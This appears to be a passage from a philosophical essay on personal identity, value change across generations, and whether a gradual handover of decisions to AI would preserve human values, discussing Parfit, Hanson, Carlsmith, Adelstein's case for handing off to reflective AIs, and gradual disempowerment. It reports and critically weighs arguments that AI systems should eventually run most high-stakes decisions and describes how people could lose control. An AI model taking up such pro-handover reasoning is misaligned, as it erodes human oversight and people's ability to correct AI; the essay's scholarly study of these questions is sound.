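When people say that a cruel Phineas is not the same person, they may only mean that he has changed a great deal. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that the experiments confuse similarity with numerical identity. They imagine Bob, who at twenty is generous and kind to animals but later becomes selfish, robs stores and kicks dogs. Nobody would conclude that Bob had ceased to exist or that the later man was a different individual.

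De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity cannot explain the asymmetry between improvement and decline. Bob would change just as much if he went from thief to kind man as he would in the other direction, yet people are more willing to say that he is still Bob when he improves. De Freitas and colleagues think that relatives who say a patient is gone often mean it, and that passports and taxes follow a legal identity that can outlast the person. They conclude that people think someone who loses their moral goodness is gone.

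Starmans and Bloom accept the asymmetry and even the explanation that people believe in a good true self, but they deny that either shows what people think it takes to continue existing. Kindness may be the most important thing about Bob, yet he could still exist without it. They compare "no longer Gage" with "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally. They also doubt that legal identity is as separate as De Freitas and colleagues suggest. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the resulting person a new legal identity, but we do not give people new legal identities when they become immoral.

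Lithuanian makes the ambiguity easier to avoid because it has one phrase for numerical sameness and another for being alike. Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika found that when they made the difference explicit, Lithuanian speakers were more willing to say that someone who had lost their memories was numerically the same person. In *One—But Not the Same*, John Schwenkler and colleagues revisited the experiments on moral change in English, looking at whether people would use the same names and pronouns for someone before and after a change, as in "he used to be kind". Measured this way, neither the direction of a moral change nor the difference between losing a conscience and losing memories had a detectable effect on identity judgments.

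Knobe offers an explanation of what people mean instead. If a physics professor runs experiments and publishes papers but ignores any evidence against her favourite theory, people tend to agree that she is a scientist in one sense but ultimately not truly a scientist. People who say she is not truly a scientist are criticising her for failing to live up to what science is really about, even though she is a scientist by the ordinary criteria. Knobe thinks "he isn't really Phineas" works the same way. Phineas could still withdraw money from his bank account, but he no longer embodies what people take Phineas to be about.

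This account explains why the asymmetry also appears with things that are not people. Participants in another study read about a physics paper that its authors had revised. They were more inclined to deny that it was really the same paper if it had lost its good parts than if it had lost its bad ones. The study found similar effects for a university, a nation and a rock band. Knobe's idea is also closer to authority than numerical identity is, because it concerns whether someone still stands for what she used to stand for. On his view, a later self can even live up to a person's values better than the earlier self did. But participants judge what Phineas is really about from the outside, and he might disagree with them.

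#### Testing debts and duties

If people really believe that someone new has replaced Phineas, this should affect what they think he owes others and what others owe him. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) tested the effect on what others owe in *The moral self and moral duties*. Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. Depending on the version, the two patients were psychologically unchanged, had lost their memories, or had lost their consciences. A cure could then save only one of them.

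| First experiment, 290 participants | Unchanged | Lost memories | Lost conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither patient is the loved one | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| Would save neither patient | 7% | 5% | 23% |

These results suggest that judgments about identity have practical consequences. But the second experiment, in which 288 participants decided whom to care for at home, did not confirm the basic effect. About as many people said that neither patient was the loved one after a loss of memories (31 per cent) as after a loss of conscience (33 per cent). When nothing had changed, 26 per cent said so. Participants felt less duty to care for a patient who had lost either memories or conscience, with no difference between the two losses.

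A weaker duty would not show that people thought the patient was someone new. In the stories about lost conscience, the patients do not react even when someone threatens to torture the people they used to love. A woman could leave her husband because he had become cruel, without doubting that he was the man she married.

Whether a changed person still owes their debts is a better test, because the answer depends less on whether anyone likes them. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, told 289 Americans about someone who takes out a $10,000 loan and gets a speeding ticket shortly before a brain injury. After treatment, she has either forgotten how to swim or lost her conscience. Participants thought she was much more of a different person if she had lost her conscience. Yet 87 per cent said that she still owed the loan and 92 per cent that she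 still had to pay the ticket, and the type of loss made no difference to these answers.

This favours Starmans and Bloom, but someone could object that people attach debts to bodies. Protzko and colleagues therefore asked about brain swaps. In one experiment, among participants who thought anyone owed the money, half took it all from the original body's account and 21 per cent took it all from the account that went with the mind. In a larger sample of 1,500 Americans, however, 35 per cent assigned a fine to the mind, 26 per cent assigned it to the body, and others split it. A later experiment compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were more likely to assign the debt to the body, perhaps because a body is easier to identify when enforcing a debt.

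In that last experiment, people's views about who owed the fine were moderately correlated (0.45) with their views about which patient was the original man. So people connect obligations with identity when there are two candidates, but in the first experiment they thought someone still owed a debt after losing her conscience. The simplest explanation is that most saw her as the same person, though greatly changed.

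### From identity to authority

Neither side of this dispute can tell us whether Ines at sixty may speak for her younger self. People may mean only that her values have changed a lot, but a person can choose to defer to someone very different from herself. Even if they mean that she is someone else, that doesn't settle the question, as the case of Parfit's replica shows.

People's answers also depend on their own values. Strohminger and Nichols cite earlier studies in which people's moral beliefs affected whether they saw a change as an expression of someone's true self. A pacifist could therefore say that Ines had lost herself, while a general could say that she had found herself. A survey would give different results in a pacifist community and an army barracks, even though the facts about Ines would be the same.

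Surveys about advance directives ask more directly about authority, in this case whose wishes doctors should respect. Earp, Latham and Tobia (2020) described a patient who had signed a directive refusing resuscitation and then lost either her good traits or her bad ones through dementia. Knobe reports that participants were no less inclined to follow the directive when she had lost her good traits, even though losing good traits reliably makes people more likely to say that someone is "not the same person."

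Other studies do find a connection. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), people tie the right to make medical decisions more to whether a patient is still herself than to how well her mind works. In a larger experiment that supported this, participants who thought a patient with dementia was still her true self tended to follow her present wishes instead of her earlier instructions.

But people may think differently about which preferences have authority when their own values are at stake. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Capacity and medical decision making in first and third person perspectives* (2024) describes a study by Toomey, Lewis and colleagues in which nearly 1,500 Americans considered someone who states a medical preference while competent and reverses it after developing dementia. Participants were more likely to want the earlier preference followed when they imagined themselves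 as the patient than when the patient was someone else. The sample was not representative even of the United States, according to The Psychologist. At twenty, Ines might similarly let a stranger abandon pacifism and spend her savings as she liked, but still want her own trust to be binding.

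## From one person to humanity

It is not obvious that a population can keep or lose values as a person can. Yet people speak of "our values" as if humanity had revised its opinions over the centuries the way Ines revised hers. They say that we used to accept cruelty we now condemn, or they hope that our values will survive the next thousand years.

### Persons and nations

Before Parfit compared persons to nations, David Hume, whom he quotes, had likened the soul to a republic. Parfit's *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982) analyzes a nation's survival as four kinds of continuity, each of which can hold in part: demographic, territorial, cultural and political.

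Some kinds of continuity survived the Norman Conquest of England in 1066 much better than others. A foreign king and his followers took over the government and most of the great estates, and French became the language of the court. But most of the population was still English and lived in the same places. Whether England was the same nation after 1066 is one of Parfit's examples of a question that need not have an answer, like the one about the club that stopped meeting.

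On this account, a nation's values are only one part of its cultural continuity. A nation can survive a complete change of moral outlook, as Ines did, if its people, territory and government continue. The economist Tyler Cowen raises a similar question about institutions in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026). He expects AI to make people rebuild all their institutions, and compares the result to the ship of Theseus.

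Humanity is harder to fit into this scheme than England, because it has never had a single government or culture. In a discussion of extinction, *‘Humanity’* points out that whether humanity survives also depends on what the word means. In the dictionary sense, humanity is all living human beings taken together, so it would survive as long as there were people, even if they cared about nothing that anyone cares about today. Someone who uses the word for a tradition of thought and feeling could say that humanity had ended while people were still alive, or that beings of another kind had inherited it.

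Parfit uses the comparison between persons and groups to argue that a person is less unified than most people think, but it does not follow that a group is more unified. He calls the belief that groups are like persons the "Reverse View", and thinks it is at best superficially true of societies and absurd when applied to the whole of mankind. The political theorist Jon Elster once compared constitutions to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but he came to think that applying concepts meant for individuals to groups can be very misleading.

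### What changes with a population

The same person exists before and after she changes her values, but a population can change its values without anyone changing their mind. Suppose everyone in a country forms their moral views by age twenty and keeps them until they die at eighty. If the young disagree with the old, a new outlook can completely replace the old one among adults in sixty years, even though nobody has taken an endorsed step.

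The country's identity survives this easily, since a nation can outlast its members. Concern survives too, but on a different basis. Ines at twenty can care about herself at sixty because she will be that woman. She will not be any of the people alive in three hundred years, so she has to care about them as she cares about other people, perhaps because they are her descendants or simply because their lives matter. Authority is weakened most, because a later generation's change of values is not a change of mind by the earlier one. If a woman dies a pacifist at eighty and her grandson joins the army, his choice does not mean that she changed her mind.

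A population also has no single mind that remembers how things were and approves the next step. Instead of memories, it has laws, books, and customs that parents teach their children. These are enough for a nation's identity, which never depended on one person's memory, and they can support concern for people in the past and future. In one respect they are better than memory, because a reader can check what a parliament resolved two centuries ago, while Ines at sixty may misremember what she believed at twenty. But records cannot approve a change. When people say that a nation endorsed one, they mean that a majority, the government or the courts did, and these may disagree.

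Even if everyone has a vote, collective approval can go wrong in a way that a consistent individual's cannot. In an invented example, three groups of equal size rank four moral codes for their country, which currently lives by code A:

| Group | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third | Ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | B | A | D | C |
| Traders | C | B | A | D |
| Soldiers | A | D | C | B |

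The farmers and traders prefer B to A, so the country adopts B. The traders and soldiers prefer C to B, so it moves to C. The farmers and soldiers prefer D to C, so it moves to D. Two-thirds of the population supports each step, but all three groups think D is worse than A. This happens without anyone's values changing, whereas Ines had to acquire new values before she could approve of a position she had once rejected.

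If the three votes happen within a few years, the same people can agree unanimously to go back to A. If the votes are spread over a century, the voters at the end may be people who grew up under C or D and prefer what they are used to, as von Weizsäcker's consumer does.

Citizens can disagree about values without affecting their country's identity or their concern for one another. But their disagreement makes it doubtful that "our values" refers to a single set, even at the start. A later generation that gives up what most people believed may be adopting what a minority believed all along. The new values would then have authority for that minority, but not for everyone else.

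Finally, the people who endorse a change are often not the people who live with it. Parfit considers a child who must undergo a hardship, either for her own benefit as an adult or for someone else's. Most people think it matters who benefits, because there is at least no unfairness if the child herself does. A nation may last long enough to benefit from a change, but the citizens who suffered for it may not, and a benefit to their grandchildren does not compensate them. Concern for a nation's future must therefore include some concern for fairness between its members, which prudence about one's own life does not require.

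Because of the same gap, earlier generations cannot consent for later ones, and later generations cannot show that they speak for earlier ones by approving of how things turned out. Ines's trust restricted money she already owned, but people who write a constitution restrict citizens who have not been born. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and he adds that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

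So the living may run their own lives whatever the dead believed, and they need not claim to speak for them. As Parfit observes, most people think their commitments do not bind their children. But some obligations to the dead remain. If someone promises a dying friend to look after his children, nobody can release her from the promise once he dies. Earlier people may keep some authority over particular things they left in others' care, as Margo might over her savings, without having any general right to decide how later people live.

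### Hanson's argument from descent

If earlier generations have so little authority over later ones, perhaps people should expect their values to disappear and not mind very much. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues for something close to this. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases three conversations in which Hanson defends his view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

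1. Human values vary greatly between cultures and have changed enormously over time.
2. Most of these changes came from new circumstances and from the success of some cultures over others. Argument and reflection had little to do with them.
3. Change is getting faster, so even without AI our descendants would come to have values that most people today would find strange or repellent.
4. People accept this risk with human descendants.
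5. AI systems will be our descendants too, so it is arbitrary to demand much closer agreement from them.

Hanson supports the first step by pointing to changed attitudes towards gods, elders, family and authority. He supports the third by saying that the economy now doubles about every fifteen years, whereas a few centuries ago doubling took a thousand years.

The second step matters most to whether the later values are still ours. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told Hanson that most people from the past would endorse most present-day values on reflection. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits, for example, might stop once he saw that he no longer needed to. If Mowshowitz is right, much of moral history consists of people correcting mistakes by standards they already had, and their ancestors would have some reason to accept the results. Hanson replied that people in the past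 held many of their attitudes to marriage, war and death without any such practical reason in mind.

We can't ask ancient Greeks what they think of the modern world, and their answers might not settle the question even if we could. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that Plato might find the modern world ordinary after living in it for a decade, but by then he might simply have got used to it.

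Hanson develops the last step in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in people shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants, and holds that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AI systems a tendency to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and he expects those systems to pass it on to their successors. He concludes that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants even when they are very different. He compares opponents of AI to someone who forbids people to leave Earth because the inhabitants of space, though her own descendants, might one day outnumber those who stayed.

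A point Parfit makes about kinship shows how little follows from this. "Relative of" is a transitive relation without degrees, so the birds outside his window are literally his relatives. But some relatives are closer than others, so he can still reasonably leave more money to his children than to his cousins or the birds. "Descendant of" works in the same way. Even if Hanson is right to apply the word to AIs, it shows only that a chain links them to us, not how much of what we care about will reach the end of it. Aaronson also objected, in Lantz's paraphrase, that people cannot learn from evolution which kinds of partiality they ought to have.

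Hanson predicts that many of humanity's present values will survive, since people are making AIs in their own image. His stronger argument is that, to be consistent, someone who fears AIs only because their values may be alien should be just as afraid of human descendants with equally alien values.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson is more worried about drift among humans. He thinks today's cultures change quickly while facing little selection, so they are probably losing traits that a society needs to survive, with falling birth rates as one result. His objection is that the new values are maladaptive, not that they aren't ours. He still recommends letting digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have without digital minds, even if the change happens much sooner.

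### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith, who imagined the galaxy-sized version of himself, grants Hanson's account of history for the sake of argument but draws a different conclusion. Suppose that human values, if nobody interfered, would drift until future people created a world that was worthless by our standards, even on reflection. Carlsmith says that anyone who wants the future to contain something of value then has a reason to try to steer it, and shouldn't accept the result just because the drift would have happened anyway.

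Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not impose their values on later people. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be equally glad that nobody had prevented their existence. The same problem arises when one person's final self approves of the changes that produced it.

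Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson cannot rely on this answer, because he denies that reflection explains much of the change. If the Greeks would have been horrified even after full reflection, their case gives us no reason to welcome a future that would horrify us in the same way. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* also points out that earlier people do not endorse losing their values through drift.

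Steering can leave room for today's opinions to change, and Carlsmith wants it to allow moral progress that people would endorse on reflection. He also denies that steering is always brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who will care only about paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button that will create Bill, who has a recognizable morality. That person has not tampered with Sally's mind, because Sally never existed. Carlsmith adds that training present-day AI systems is less like choosing between buttons and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. The same is true of much influence between human generations, since parents and teachers shape children who already exist.

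Even on these assumptions, Carlsmith is uneasy about controlling what future people value, and the differences between a person and a population help explain why. When Ines restricts her trust, she limits what she herself can do later, whereas a generation that shapes its successors' values is deciding for other people, who cannot yet object. Carlsmith's argument is a reason to care where values are heading, but it leaves open how much we may control them.

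Anyone who tries to steer must also decide what to preserve. In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson raised this difficulty with the AI researcher Katja Grace. Someone may not mind if a favourite song disappears as long as people still listen to hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music, or even if music disappears as long as people enjoy something similarly complex and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. Her answer does not settle which level to preserve, but people can reject a future that preserves none of them without knowing exactly which one matters most to them.

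### An unbroken chain

Some transhumanists accept enormous changes in values over time, provided that a fairly continuous chain connects people today with their eventual successors. Weir reports Susan Schneider's outline of such a path, from moderate enhancements such as brain implants, through uploading or artificial nervous systems, to superintelligent posthumans. People who lived through every stage could at least approve of each change in themselves. In a chain of generations, nobody could do this, because nobody would live to see more than a few of the changes.

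According to Lantz's paraphrase, Aaronson thought people would be comfortable with each generation changing by 1 per cent, even if the world eventually became very different, while an abrupt takeover would seem to them like an alien invasion. He made the same point about himself. He has almost nothing in common with the two-year-old he once was, but he identifies with his thirty-year-old self, who can identify with his twenty-year-old self, and so on.

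If each generation replaces 1 per cent of the remaining original values, half are gone after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, and nine-tenths after 230 generations, or less than 6,000 years. Digital minds whose values changed by 1 per cent a month would lose half in under six years. Hanson told Aaronson that change in AI would also be continuous, since each version would be much like the one before it. If a chain of small steps were all that mattered, it would make no difference whether each step took months or decades.

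Aaronson's better reason to prefer gradual change was that an abrupt takeover leaves people much less opportunity to influence what replaces them. But as with Ines, the extra time helps only if people use it.

Evolution provides a chain of small changes far longer than any in human history. Some of our ancestors hundreds of millions of years ago were fish, and each generation closely resembled its parents. If each generation could have judged the next, it might have concluded that its offspring had turned out much as they should. Yet their descendants now care about religion and national prestige. We descend from those fish as truly as we do from our great-grandparents, but nobody thinks we are carrying out the fish's wishes.

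AI systems could diverge even further, because they would not have the biological limits on change that animals have. Engineers might find ways to make each system preserve its predecessor's goals, but people would also have to agree to use those methods. Even then, competition could push a society of such systems in a direction few of its members wanted. The society as a whole might disregard human beings even if each system still cared about them a little.

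## Whether the reasoning licenses a gradual handover to AI

If a long series of small changes can leave a person's values her own, perhaps a civilization could also keep its values while slowly letting AI systems make more of its decisions. The argument would go like this:

1. Values that people reach through small endorsed steps remain theirs, however far the steps take them.
2. People could hand over most important decisions to AI systems through steps of this kind.
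3. So the values by which those systems then ran the world would still be ours.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people make. Aaronson came close to the claim about small steps when he said that people would be comfortable with each generation changing by 1 per cent. Hanson expects AI to change continuously, with each version much like the last. He reaches something like the conclusion when he calls future AIs our descendants. So does the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calls such machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form" in a passage that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes.

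Forty years of small, approved changes leave Ines the same person at sixty that she was at twenty, but they do not give her the authority to speak for her younger self. The argument for a gradual handover therefore works only if "ours" means "connected to us by an unbroken chain", which would reassure few people who worry about a handover. However, someone can defend a handover on grounds that don't involve small steps.

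### Adelstein's case for handing over

The fullest recent defence is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose real name is Matthew Adelstein according to Forethought, the research organization that published the essay. He argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided these systems think carefully about morality and change their values when they find good reasons to. He thinks developers could make AIs more compassionate and honourable than evolution made us. He also thinks AIs could become far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

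Adelstein compares three possible futures. In the first and best, the correct moral values guide how the world uses its resources. In the second, a compromise among reasonable moral views guides it. In the third, nothing in particular guides it, much as today. He guesses that the second and third futures would each have less than a tenth of the value of the one before. He expects the third if humans stay in charge, because few people spend much time working out what would be best and even fewer act on their conclusions.

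He compares a handover to the way each generation takes over from the one before. Nobody decides on a particular day to put the young in charge, and most people would oppose fixing today's values forever, even though they expect to disagree with their descendants. AIs could take over just as gradually if governments gave digital minds political rights. There could eventually be so many of them that they would make nearly all decisions.

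The comparison leaves out an important difference. The young inherit a country as the old die, and then they govern themselves. After a handover to AI, the people who used to decide would still be alive, and AI would govern them and their children.

#### Lock-in or drift

Adelstein presents a dilemma to anyone who would rather keep human values in control. Over very long periods, the values behind the most important decisions will either stay roughly the same or change. Keeping them the same would require a frightening degree of control, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their morality on every later society. If they change without guidance, he expects the values that spread most efficiently to dominate, whether or not anyone today would admire them. Unfamiliar values are therefore not a drawback specific to handing control to AIs that reflect.

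This is a good reply to people who object only that values would change, but some changes are better than others. Ines's values were likely to change over forty years, and she could reasonably have preferred changes that came from seeing a war to those that came from working at a ministry. A civilization could likewise keep revising its views and slow down when it doubted where they were heading. Adelstein thinks this could not last, because AIs will become so much more capable than people that competition will favour letting them decide.

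#### Six conditions

Adelstein would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that met six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that they are not scheming, either from how they behave when they could misbehave or from studying their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths, and they sometimes hold moral views that people don't. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better at philosophy than the best humans.
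- No lock-in: they keep revising their values in response to new evidence.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions they take on, and vastly more capable than people before they take on most of them.
- Testing: they have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company, and have advised humans on more important ones.

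These conditions would make a handover much less reckless, but they would also limit what people could endorse in advance. Since the AIs must remain free to change their values, people could approve only the method, not the values the AIs would end up with. Joe, similarly, could approve only the lessons that would turn him into the galaxy-sized version of himself. It would also be hard to check the AIs' philosophical ability once it exceeded our own, a problem Adelstein discussed in an interview with Forethought.

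#### Alien values and good decisions

Some people might dislike what reflective AIs concluded, even if it was correct. Adelstein suggests a deal in which humans would run the solar system by their own values, while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe, which most people care much less about. He also argues that we have reason to do what we would want if we knew more and reflected better. For example, someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to stop, because she would refuse the drink if she knew about the poison. He thinks that if there are moral truths, our idealized selves would care about them, so we should change our values to match.

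The poisoned drink is an easy case because the drinker already wants to live, and anyone could explain the danger to her. The harder cases are like the giant Joe's ideal world, which the actual Joe cannot assess.

Adelstein's argument doesn't require AIs to be continuous with us. He finds it plausible that collective decisions should be judged by how good they are, not by who makes them. We already let elected representatives decide for us, and few people object that children cannot vote. Giving humans a veto over much wiser AIs could be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If digital minds vastly outnumber humans, and AIs are more likely than humans to take those minds' interests seriously, he estimates a handover would benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost influence.

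If there are moral truths and AIs can find them, their conclusions can be right even if they are not ours. Adelstein leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge. But people have no way to tell who made the better moral decision that is comparable to how they agree on who won a game of chess.

If there are no moral truths, it matters again whose values the AIs follow. In that case, Adelstein wants them to act like a parliament of the moral views humans would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up wanting to maximize total welfare, that view would get half the seats. But different ways of reflecting could lead to different parliaments. To claim that one of them represents us, Adelstein would have to explain why the idealized humans behind it have the authority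 to speak for actual humans, and Carlsmith found no procedure that could settle this.

### Changed values and displaced people

Ines's values changed while she remained in control of her life, but a handover to AI could reduce how much everyone's values affect what happens, even if those values stayed the same.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities in a mathematical model of a person who relies on an AI adviser. Her situation may be "goals intact and hands tied", or it may be "hands free and aim moved". The model measures her disempowerment at a given time as a difference:

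disempowerment = what she could have achieved without the adviser − what she can expect now that she relies on it

Both terms use the goals she had at the start. If she could have achieved 10 alone and now expects 6, her disempowerment is 4. A benevolent adviser lowers this figure, so it could be small even if she had lost much of her ability to get what she wants through her own choices. Adelstein would care mostly about how well things went for her, while many people who fear a handover would care about the ability she had lost. The model covers only limits on her ability to pursue her goals and leaves changes in the goals themselves for later work.

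Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how a whole population could lose power without any AI trying to seize it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. People influence them deliberately as voters and consumers, but also simply because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

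Wages have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and most people influence what companies produce by spending them. If AI systems did the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers unless governments redistributed it. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens than states funded by taxing them, and the same could be true of a state funded by taxing AI companies. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but he might not need them if he had autonomous weapons.

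Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people could be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can now produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

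None of this requires anyone's values to change. It is as if Ines had stayed a pacifist all her life but her trustees had stopped answering her letters. The argument from small endorsed steps is about people who come to want different things, so it cannot show that a world where people's wishes no longer had any effect would still reflect their values.

In practice, the two processes could reinforce each other. Culture shapes what people want, and AI systems could come to write most of the stories people read and serve as companions to many people. Ideas that severely harmed the people who held them have tended to die out along with those people's communities. This check on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems could spread ideas without human help. After decades in such a culture, people might be content to have little influence. Their contentment would be weak evidence that they had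 lost nothing important, just as anyone's approval of a change is weak evidence once they have got used to it.

A handover could also include a stage in which humans still take part in everything but express their own values less and less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. Such teams could be more efficient than people working without AI, yet produce work that consistently reflects different values. If so, the teams would outcompete those people, and important work would drift away from human values while humans were still involved in it. The study does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, which is reasonable because people defer to doctors and accountants every day.

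*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, saying they assume that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may be too simple, since people who saw their influence shrinking could resist while they still had some. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Their account is more convincing about the direction of the incentives than about how much influence people would lose.

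### Continuity through training on human writing

Displacement might matter less if the AIs that replaced us were, in some sense, us. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because developers had trained AI on human writing and the human spirit would therefore live on.

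Whether an AI could be one of us at all depends on what we are, according to Sauchelli in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. If we are essentially human organisms, no AI made of silicon can be one of us. If we are minds, an AI with the right mental states might be, unless those states require living tissue. Sauchelli doubts that present systems qualify because he is not convinced that a digital system could have the kind of consciousness that matters to our identity.

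He also considers a wider definition of humanity that includes any organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. This would allow for further evolution, but people who hope to upload their minds cannot define humanity's survival this way, because they expect to survive without a living body.

Even if an AI could be one of us, it would not necessarily be continuous with anyone. A newborn baby is one of us, but she has nobody else's memories or intentions. A language model might pick up a few of one woman's opinions and turns of phrase from her writing, but that is far too little for the strong connectedness that psychological continuity requires. Picking up a few from each of millions of other people doesn't make it continuous with them, just as reading a thousand books doesn't make someone continuous with their authors.

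Parfit would not object to text as a cause, since he thinks any cause can preserve what matters. But text preserves little of any one person. A model trained on a record of everything someone had said and done would more plausibly be continuous with her, and would be more like the replica on Mars.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) suggests that psychological continuity in a digital agent would require a memory that carried its beliefs, intentions and dispositions forward, and a core of characteristics that changed slowly, if at all. She thinks the best candidate for a continuous subject in present systems is a single conversation, because the model carries information forward from each step to the next. But these links connect an AI with its own earlier stages, not with the people whose writing its developers used.

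Sekatskaya calls an agent's core its "personality frame", which includes its reasoning abilities, stable preferences and higher-order goals. An agent develops freely if it changes from within and in ways that fit this frame. If programmers overwrite its values, they are manipulating it, much as a hypnotist manipulates a person. This standard is stricter than requiring only an unbroken chain of small changes, since such a chain could take an agent well outside its original frame.

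Her account also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to pass on human values through training. The more firmly developers impose those values on an AI, the less the values are its own, but if they let it develop its own character, they can be less sure that it will keep human values.

Values can also survive without any continuity between the minds that hold them. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses how users recognize an AI's character without first deciding whether it is the same individual, and suggests that the continuity of a character may matter independently of the continuity of whatever has it. Human values could similarly last in beings who were not continuous with any human, as Ines's pacifism lasts in her niece. This is the most promising sense in which an AI's values could be ours. But it depends on what the AI values, and it would apply equally to an AI that a company built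 in a year and to one reached through a long series of small steps.

Institutions can have a stronger kind of continuity. If a ministry replaced one official a month with an AI system, it could still be the same ministry, with the same laws and records, after the last human had left. A civilization might survive a handover in the same way. In Otsuka's terms, the ministry might become something new, whereas the AIs would only replace the officials. But the ministry's survival would be little comfort to citizens if it no longer served them.

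### Steps under pressure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could push people to hand over control whether or not they endorse it. Firms that insist on close human oversight could lose business to firms that don't, and governments could fear falling behind their rivals.

An invented example shows how everyone could choose a step that nobody wants everyone to take. Two shipping companies must each decide whether to keep human managers or let AI systems run the business. The table shows how satisfied the first company's owners would be with each outcome. The same values apply to the second company's owners, with the roles reversed.

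| | Rival keeps human managers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human managers | 3 | 1 |
| Automate | 4 | 2 |

A company does one point better by automating, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore automate and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept their managers. Each has a good reason for its decision, but neither approves of the result, and both might welcome a law that stopped them.

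Competition does not always undermine endorsement. A hospital may adopt an AI system because a rival has one, and still be glad to have it because it saves patients. One test is whether people would prefer everyone taking the step to nobody taking it. The hospital passes this test, but the shipping companies do not.

People can also approve of a step for good reasons and overlook its effect on the next one. When AI takes over most work, taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens would be an obvious way to protect them from poverty. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Having the state protect people from harmful AI-made culture would similarly give officials more control over what people read and hear. Voters might support both policies without approving of a society in which they had so little power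 over the government.

Adelstein says a good handover could resemble gradual disempowerment in some respects, but with morally scrupulous AIs instead of profit-maximizing ones. He expects people would still face explicit decisions along the way, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians may by then rely on AI systems to write legislation and even to tell them what the law is. They could still vote, but they would have little independent basis for deciding how.

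Adelstein predicts that competition will eventually favour AI control, which makes it even harder to show that people endorse the handover. If they would hand over control regardless of what they thought, their agreement would do little to make the outcome theirs. He can reply that people should still try to influence which AIs take over. That is sensible advice if he is right about the competition, but it justifies choosing one handover over another without showing that people freely chose to hand over control at all.

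#### Steps that people cannot take back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It notes that their formal authority could outlast that influence. A constitution might let citizens dismiss the AI systems that run their courts, for example, but that right would be of little use if no human had trained as a judge for thirty years. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in such skills even before AI can fully replace them, because they will anticipate the replacement.

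People can endorse a step they cannot reverse, as many do when they decide to have a child. But prospective parents can learn from billions of other parents, while no civilization has handed itself over to AI. Parents also decide mainly for their own family, whereas a generation that permanently handed over control would be deciding for everyone born later, including people who would have wanted to take it back.

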